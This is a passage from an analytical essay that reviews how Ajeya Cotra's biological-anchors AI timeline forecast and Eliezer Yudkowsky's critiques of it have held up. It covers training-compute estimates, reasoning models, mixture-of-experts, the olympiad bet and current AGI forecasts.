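Crox then averaged three scenarios, which gave 2026, 2027 to 2028, and 2035, to get about 2030. According to Crox, Epoch AI's numbers account for only about half of the change. The other half depends on the guess of 2.5%, which he admits is hard to support with evidence. He considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable. Alexander, however, attributes the 2030 date to Epoch AI's numbers alone, and gives Davidson's original date as 2043.

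The aggressive scenario, which started from 10% and had AI doing all tasks by the end of 2026, has almost certainly failed. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### The largest training runs and the lowest anchors

Cotra's compute requirements assume the methods of 2020, so comparing a later model with them means multiplying its training compute by the gain from algorithms since then. The last column shows the result, assuming a threefold gain each year.

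| Model | Year | Estimated training compute | Equivalent with 2020 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 to 8 × 10^26 FLOP |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 2 × 10^28 FLOP |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | About 5 × 10^25 FLOP | About 10^28 FLOP |

Training GPT-4 took at least twenty times the 10^24 FLOP that a brain performs by the age of 32. The model was still less capable than an adult, which supports Cotra's decision to raise that figure a thousandfold. By 2025, training compute for the leading models had reached about 10^28 FLOP in 2020 terms, the median of her lifetime anchor, but they had not transformed the economy. This counts against the lifetime anchor, though she had given it only 5% of the weight.

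The more important tests have not happened yet. If training compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, the leading models would reach 10^31 FLOP, the median for a brain-sized network with a short horizon, in about 2028. They would reach the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP in 2031 or 2032.

Alexander thinks the short-horizon anchor has already failed. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, has found that they can complete most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, but nobody has AGI. However, METR's time horizon is how long a person would need for a task that the AI completes half the time, while Cotra's is how long a model goes without feedback during training. A model could get feedback every few seconds in training and still learn to do a task that takes hours, which is one of the shortcuts she described. To refute the short-horizon anchor, someone would have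 to train a network with around 10^31 FLOP in 2020 terms and find that it still fell short.

The estimates for closed models are rough. When a developer publishes a model's size, anyone can calculate the training compute as six operations per parameter for each word or word-piece of training text. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and about 15 trillion word-pieces, took roughly 4 × 10^25 FLOP by this method. Crox had to guess the sizes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from their prices. The figures for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 come from *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 reply to the retrospective, which quotes a chatbot's summary of Epoch AI's estimates. There is no reliable public figure for the leading closed models of 2026.

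If those figures are right, GPT-5 used less than half as much training compute as GPT-4.5 and only about twice as much as GPT-4. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each used roughly 100 times as much as the model before. OpenAI had found other ways to improve its models, giving them more practice on problems whose answers a computer can check and letting them use more computation on each answer (test-time compute). Cotra's model has no term for test-time compute, and critics disagree about how much this omission matters.

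It is also unclear whether algorithms are still improving threefold a year. Three estimates collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) fall between about three- and fourfold a year. But MIRI points out that the best-known study behind the threefold figure covers only 2012 to 2023 and the first stage of training, on text, so it misses the techniques that distinguish GPT-5 from GPT-4.5.

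### Cotra's own revisions

In 2022 Cotra gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Two years earlier she had given 15% by 2036, so her odds for that date roughly tripled, from about 0.18 to 0.54.

Her main reason was that she now required less of the model. In 2020 she had pictured one that could do almost everything remote workers do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research. If the field were ten years from building an AI scientist, AI systems that made its research ten times faster would cut the wait to one year. She also decided that such a system might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which made training on short horizons more plausible. She expected growing investment to speed up algorithmic progress, but she did not simply raise her rate for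 it.

She also decided that she had underestimated the computation a dollar bought in 2020 by nearly a factor of ten, but that correction may have been a mistake. If GPT-4.5 used a little over 10^26 FLOP and cost $400 million, OpenAI got about 2.5 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. That is closer to her original forecast for 2025, 4 × 10^17, than to the corrected one, which would be nearly 4 × 10^18.

Readers noticed that Cotra's new probabilities were oddly spread across the years. She gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2026 but only another 5% for the next four years. The yearly chance was almost 4% between 2036 and 2040, then 1% in the 2040s. Cotra replied that the numbers would probably shift if she thought about them more, but she defended a peak followed by a decline. She argued that companies could raise their spending quickly because it had started so low. If this did not produce transformative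 AI, spending could not keep growing at that rate, and the yearly chance would fall.

By 2025, Cotra put the chance of reaching a milestone well short of transformative AI at 25% by 2028 and 50% by 2031 or 2032. Her 2020 model gives about 5% and 10% for transformative AI by those dates. In a February 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, she expected that in the early 2030s AI would beat the best human experts at any task done remotely on a computer.

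She has also underestimated near-term progress. In January 2026 she forecast that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours. A few weeks later METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could already do so on 12-hour tasks, with a range of about 5 to 66 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) she raised her forecast to more than 100 hours. She still gave a 10% chance that AI would take over all AI research during 2026, and thought this much more likely within three to five years.

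Ajeya Cotra's median has moved about twenty years earlier since 2020. Part of that shift corrects the old forecast, but she has also changed the event she is forecasting, from an economy growing ten times faster to AI with particular abilities.

### Is a date in the 2050s still plausible?

According to Alexander, current forecasts run from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and the later dates come mainly from people who expect present methods to fail. The forecasts closest to Cotra's approach support his account. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier again in its next update. Its model is still based on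 effective compute, but it estimates how much is needed from METR's time horizons instead of from the brain.

| Forecaster | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First "weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Cotra | AI better than the best experts at any remote computer task | Early 2030s |
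| Toby Ord | Transformative AI | 2038 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI | 2050 |

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, means AI that could take over the world and at least double the pace of science. He told Wiblin that he couldn't rule out such AI arriving within nine months.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026, is the main evidence against Alexander. The panel's median date of 2050 is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median panellist thought 80% likely. The panel's overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40%, and its unconditional median is later than 2050.

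The institute's definition is demanding because AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the hardest one. But this doesn't justify Alexander's claim, because Cotra's event was at least as demanding. An economy growing at 30% a year probably requires AI with most of those abilities, and then time for companies to use it. The panel's record is a better reason to discount its forecast, since the institute itself says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

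Cotra's framework now makes a date in the 2050s hard to defend. Suppose effective compute keeps growing at the measured rate until 2030. After that, physical compute slows to the 1.9-fold yearly growth she forecast, and algorithms soon stop improving, at 100,000 times their 2020 efficiency, the largest gain she allowed. Under these assumptions, a project would still reach 10^35 FLOP around 2035. The requirement would have to be about 3 × 10^39 FLOP, thirty times her median for the long-horizon network, to delay the date until 2052.

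Someone who still expects AGI around 2050 therefore has to believe that the requirement is close to the computation evolution used, that growth will slow much sooner or more sharply, or that effective compute is a poor measure of progress towards AGI. Some evidence supports the third belief. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists AI's continuing difficulty in running a business alongside the jump in AI companies' revenue. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also failed Epoch AI's test of ordinary office work while they led its index of capabilities.

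## 2022–2026: how the critics' own predictions held up

Yudkowsky's 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* gives no year for AGI, but it contains several predictions that people can now check. The most specific concerns language models like GPT.

### Scaling GPT without changing it

His prediction was about "the exact GPT architecture", scaled up to the size of a brain and trained with 2021's gradient descent. He mostly suspected that its loss would level off "not very far beyond the GPT-3 level", so it would behave like GPT-4, "but not much better". GPT-4 didn't exist yet, so he was guessing how good it would be.

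GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was a bigger step than Yudkowsky had suggested it would be. It answered 86% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, up from 44% for GPT-3. Two weeks after the release, Yudkowsky told the podcast host Lex Fridman that GPT-4 had got further than he had thought stacking more layers would take it. He added that OpenAI had not disclosed what else it had changed.

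Meta's Llama 3.1 is a cleaner test because Meta published the design. Its engineers used a standard transformer, much like GPT-3's, because they expected a simple design to train more reliably. Llama 3.1 used roughly as much training compute as GPT-4 and scored 87% on the same exam. The old design can therefore reach at least GPT-4's level, although Meta also trained the model on fifty times as much text as GPT-3 and then trained it further.

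Nobody has run the full experiment, because Cotra's brain-sized network would have more than 700 times as many parameters as Llama 3.1. The closest test of scale alone is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 and trained with at least four times as much compute as GPT-4. OpenAI has not published the model's design, but did not train it to reason at length before answering. The table gives OpenAI's own percentage scores for GPT-4.5, its everyday model GPT-4o, and o3-mini, a small model trained to reason.

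| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15.0 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, so scaling had not stopped working. Under the 2020 scaling formula, five times the compute lowers the loss by only 8%, so forecasters should have expected modest gains. But OpenAI charged developers fifteen times as much for each word GPT-4.5 wrote as for GPT-4o, and ended their access to it in July 2025. Yudkowsky was wrong if he meant that the loss would stop falling around GPT-4, but closer to the truth if he meant that this kind of scaling would soon stop being worth the money. Not every developer agrees even with that. Oriol Vinyals, one of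 the leaders of Google's Gemini project, said in November 2025 that better training on text had helped produce an unusually large improvement in Gemini 3, and that he saw no barrier to further gains.

The last column of the table shows the effect of reinforcement learning, or learning from reward. The Chinese company DeepSeek measured this effect more directly by comparing the same network before and after. Its engineers took a model that had learned only from text, set it problems whose answers a computer could check, and adjusted its parameters to make successful chains of reasoning more likely. Accuracy on the AIME problems rose from 16% to 78%. DeepSeek put the cost of the reinforcement learning for its released model, R1, at about $294,000, or 5% of the $5.6 million it had spent on the final run of text training.

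Using more compute at test time improves results further. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, solved 74% of the AIME problems with one attempt at each, 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a scoring procedure chose among 1,000. GPT-3 had no comparable way to use a thousand times more computation on one question.

### Mixture-of-experts

Yudkowsky gave mixture-of-experts (MoE) as an example of a cheaper way to train AI models, but wrote, "It's not my mainline prediction that MoE actually goes anywhere." He added that he would not have drawn attention to the method if he had thought it promising, because he did not want AGI to come sooner.

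In these models, much of the network consists of many smaller parts, called experts, and a small component selects a few of them to process each word. The method already worked at large scale when he published the essay. That month, Google described GLaM, a model with 1.2 trillion parameters that used about half as many operations per word as GPT-3 and gave better results on average.

Developers now widely use the mixture-of-experts design. Google said in February 2024 that Gemini 1.5 used it. Meta adopted it for Llama 4 in April 2025, and OpenAI used it in the models it released for anyone to download that August. In December 2025 Nvidia pointed out that the top ten open models in the Artificial Analysis ranking all used it. The press has reported since 2023 that GPT-4 uses it too, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed this.

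DeepSeek's V3, the model behind R1, needed less computation to train because it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each word or word-piece. At six operations per parameter used, training it on 14.8 trillion word-pieces took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using every parameter each time would have taken eighteen times as much. Training Llama 3.1 took nearly twelve times as much computation as training V3, and the two did about equally well on MMLU. Better data and other improvements account for some of that difference in computation.

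His guess about mixture-of-experts was wrong, but the outcome supports his larger argument. He had written that even a small change like this would overturn Cotra's calculation if it reduced the computation required by more than half every two years. Algorithms as a whole improved about threefold a year, well above that rate. However, he thought the saving might come from training slices of a brain-sized network on fewer examples, whereas in practice engineers train all the experts together on as much text as before. Cotra's method can also easily treat the change as a fall in the computation required. Her estimate of the rate was wrong, but a better one would have covered it.

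### Are reasoning models a new paradigm?

Yudkowsky wrote that "three decades is enough time for some big paradigm shifts," but he did not predict one by any particular year. He allowed that AGI might arrive as early as 2025 through technology much like that of 2021, in which case Cotra's forecast would have failed for some other reason. The survival of deep learning until 2026 therefore doesn't count against him. People disagree about whether reasoning models are already the shift he expected.

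Scott Alexander thinks Yudkowsky's prediction has not held up. In his Astral Codex Ten retrospective, he identifies only two changes of trend in the history of AI. The largest training runs began to grow faster around 2010, and the length of the tasks that AI can complete began to grow faster around 2024, with test-time compute. He finds the 2024 change interesting but well short of the insight he thought Yudkowsky was predicting. It affected a quantity that Cotra wasn't measuring, and he thinks it was probably too small to matter in a calculation spanning twelve orders of magnitude.

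In a reply to Alexander on LessWrong, one writer argues that reasoning models are exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky was talking about. GPT-5 broke the pattern of hundredfold increases in training compute, the writer argues, so something other than scale must explain much of the recent speed-up. The writer concedes that the change doesn't feel as large as the move to transformers. Reasoning models did change how performance grows with compute, and Cotra's forecast depended on that relationship.

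One commenter defended Cotra by arguing that test-time compute was a one-time gain worth about two years of progress, since developers can spend only so much on each answer before hiring a person is cheaper. The commenter also estimated that reinforcement learning is between a thousand and a million times less efficient than training on text, and argued that its early gains came quickly only because developers had started from almost nothing. If this is right, progress will slow as reinforcement learning becomes a large part of the cost of training.

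Reasoning models still fit the latest paradigm listed in Yudkowsky's essay, which was to train enormous networks with gradient descent and then run them. Gradient descent sets their parameters, which stay fixed while the model answers. Yudkowsky also classed improved mixture-of-experts models as "very much within the deep learning paradigm", and reasoning models differ from GPT-3 about as much as those do.

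Alexander is therefore right about the label. But Yudkowsky also said that the builders of AGI would use a method that "eats computing power in a different way" from the one Cotra imagined. Reasoning models do this, with large gains on some tasks. A small reasoning model far outperformed GPT-4.5 in competition mathematics but did much worse than GPT-4o on factual questions. A forecaster who tracked only training compute in 2024 would have missed most of the gain in mathematics. Nobody has shown how much of that gain carries over to the work AGI would have to do, so neither side can say how far it moved the date of AGI.

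### Yudkowsky's dates and bets

Nobody can yet check whether AGI will come "well before 2050", as Yudkowsky's behaviour implied, but he has made more specific statements elsewhere.

In January 2017 Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 as a bet. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI beyond human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan paid in advance because he could not collect if the world ended. The bet is at even odds, but it also works as a loan to Yudkowsky at about 5.5% a year above inflation. If he could otherwise have borrowed at 2% above inflation, the bet was worth taking even if he thought the chance of doom was only about 35%. He has said that it doesn't necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance", and part of the joke was that Caplan has a habit of winning his bets. Because the bet is on extinction, Caplan would still win if a safe AGI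 arrived in 2028.

In December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that he did not expect AGI to come just from scaling ChatGPT, and guessed that AGI would take surprisingly long. He added that people conceiving a child that day might have "a fair chance" of seeing the child reach kindergarten. A commenter on his December 2025 post, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, calculated that such a child would start kindergarten in about September 2028 and took this as a rough median, but "a fair chance" is too vague to support a firm conclusion. Yudkowsky's expectation about scaling has held up so far, since developers added reinforcement learning instead of relying on scale alone.

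His essay also predicted that two years before the end of the world, somebody would publish another biologically inspired estimate putting AGI thirty years away. Estimates from Cotra's framework no longer put it that far off. John Crox's 2025 update gave about 2030, five years ahead. If AGI arrives in the next few years, the essay's prediction will have failed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has already won a bet with Paul Christiano about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest of six very hard problems for school pupils. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records that in late 2021 Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would earn a gold medal by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. They staked reputation instead of money. Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credit, log₂(16/8), if an AI won gold, and Christiano would gain 0.13 bits, log₂(92/84), if none did. *Will an AI get gold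 on any International Math Olympiad*, a market on the prediction site Manifold, required a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had fully solved enough of that year's problems for gold.

Within days of the International Math Olympiad, Google and OpenAI each announced that a language model had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. The contest's coordinators graded Google's answers, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's. Willison, in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying that the model worked under the same rules as the contestants, without tools or internet access, and that its training was not specific to the task.

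Luck played a part in the result. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was far beyond anything AI had solved. If the fifth problem had been slightly harder, both companies would have missed gold. But Google's systems had missed gold by only one point the year before, although they took up to three days on some problems. With easier problems, an AI could have won gold that year.

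The bet tests how fast AI progressed, but it is weak evidence on whether anyone can date AGI from computing power. Cotra's model doesn't predict olympiad scores, and believers in scaling and believers in new ideas could both have explained the medal. Both men had thought the medal unlikely. The result gave Yudkowsky one bit of evidence, which doubles the odds in his favour, so a reader who had trusted the two men's forecasts equally should now favour Yudkowsky's two to one.

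### Who deserves the credit?

Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, accused Open Philanthropy of letting mistaken beliefs about timelines and risk control its funding, citing Cotra's report as an example. In the comments he called his 2021 essay clearly correct in retrospect, and blamed the organization more than Cotra. People who had worked with Open Philanthropy replied that many of its staff expected AGI sooner than Cotra's median forecast, and that much of its safety funding was aimed at those earlier dates. This is a fair defence of the funding, but it doesn't make Cotra's forecast better.

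Alexander's retrospective started a second argument in 2026. He was encouraged that Cotra's forecast would have been close to current ones if she had corrected a single input, but he also wrote that one bad estimate "can ruin the whole project". In the LessWrong reply, the author wrote that a forecast should be judged by whether it was correct, and that Cotra's was bad and Yudkowsky's much better.

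The author's reason concerns Fermi estimation, which multiplies several rough guesses to estimate a quantity that nobody has measured. If an estimate multiplies five guesses, each off by a factor of two in a random direction, some of the errors cancel and the result is typically off by a factor of 2^√5, or about 4.7. But if one guess is wildly wrong, the answer is too, however good the others are.

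Cotra's mistake shows another limit of the method, which the reply doesn't mention. Errors in growth rates compound. She assumed that algorithms would improve by a factor of 1.3 a year, and the measured factor was 3. That makes her estimate of algorithmic progress wrong by a factor of 2.3 after one year and about 4,000 (2.3^10) after ten. An error in the estimate of the brain's computing speed stays the same size however long the forecast runs, so someone building such a model should spend the most time on the growth rates.

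The author also thought that the evolution anchor should have made readers distrust the rest of the report, because more than 90% of its computation comes from nematodes, tiny worms. Alexander had answered that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. The author compared this to an economist whose growth forecast includes a 10% chance of the Second Coming and a 10% chance that aliens will share their technology, and argued that nobody would trust the rest of the forecast even if the two cancelled out. This criticism is unfair to the evolution anchor as an upper bound, since an upper bound on the computation evolution needed has to count every nervous system, and most animals are tiny. But Cotra also used the figure as one of the hypotheses in her average, where a loose upper bound does not belong.

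Daniel Kokotajlo gave the best evidence that the framework was useful. He recalled replacing the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet with his own estimates and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why he didn't admit that the intuition came first, if the same method could just as easily give 2050. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed they were still central. Another commenter compared Cotra's formula to the Drake equation, which multiplies several factors to estimate the number of civilizations in the galaxy. Drake's own guesses gave anything from a thousand to a hundred million, but that range doesn't make the equation wrong.

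Cotra deserves some credit for a formula that others can correct with data, even if its first answer was wrong. Epoch AI had measured most of the trends in Cotra's formula within five years, whereas astronomers still can't measure most of the factors in the Drake equation. The credit doesn't extend to the 2052 date or to the computing requirement, which nobody has measured.

Yudkowsky thinks the useful knowledge doesn't fit into a model. In the 2026 thread he told a story about a retired engineer who finds the fault in a machine, marks the place with chalk and bills the company $5 for making the mark and $495 for knowing where to put it. Yudkowsky compared Cotra's 169 pages to the $5, and said that only valid reasoning and final accuracy should count. This is a good warning against trusting a report because it is long. But the company could see that the machine worked again, and nobody could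 check Yudkowsky's judgement that way in 2021. Readers had only his record, which included his failed forecast of 2020.

Another commenter gave a better example of when to refuse to forecast a number. In 2015 his employers asked him to estimate the size of the 2025 market for carbon fibre in cars. Reasonable assumptions produced estimates more than a thousandfold apart, so he persuaded his employers to publish a flowchart of possible developments instead. Cotra's range for the computing requirement was far wider, but it translated into a range of dates spanning decades, which is narrow enough to be useful.

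Of the critics, nostalgebraist came closest to finding the report's fault. His main complaint, that the report depended on Moore's law, turned out to matter little, because chip prices fell about as forecast. But Astral Codex Ten points out that he also remarked, almost as an aside, that the forecast for algorithmic progress deserved even more caution. That forecast did prove wrong, though he hadn't said in which direction.

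According to a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) predicted in 2022 that the largest training runs would cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. By early 2025, GPT-4.5 had already cost more than their 2050 figure, according to one estimate. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion in 2025 was too high, but much closer than theirs.

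Some informal guesses did better than her median, judged by today's forecasts. A participant described a 2017 exercise at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*. Eight people drew their probabilities for AGI without seeing one another's answers. Their medians ran from 2024 to 2079, and the middle one was 2034. A few machine-learning researchers were arguing around that time that AGI might be only five years away, which may have influenced the group. The result supports Yudkowsky's view that informed judgement can beat a long calculation, although the participants did write down numbers that others could check.

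Yudkowsky argues that he did better by saying "I don't know" than Cotra did by saying something wrong, and that he gave a direction only because people insisted on one. Another commenter objected that he had implied dates through the Caplan bet and the kindergarten tweet, and that Cotra's had not obviously aged worse. The commenter guessed that her 2050 median for transformative AI would have meant about 2056 for an AI able to kill everyone and run the economy by itself. If late 2028 is a fair reading of Yudkowsky's tweet, the midpoint between the two dates is 2042, and his date will prove closer than hers only if such an AI arrives before then.

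Yudkowsky's refusal to name a year also limits how much credit he can earn. Cotra gave transformative AI about a 50% chance by 2052. Under the scoring rule from the olympiad bet, someone certain that it would arrive by then would gain log₂(1/0.5), or one bit, if it did. Someone who gave it a 50% chance by 2031, when Cotra gave it 10%, would gain log₂(0.5/0.1), or 2.3 bits, if it arrived by then and lose 0.85 bits if it didn't. By naming no year, Yudkowsky avoided the risk of that loss, but even if AGI arrives in 2028, he can gain no more than one bit for his essay, the same amount he won on the olympiad.
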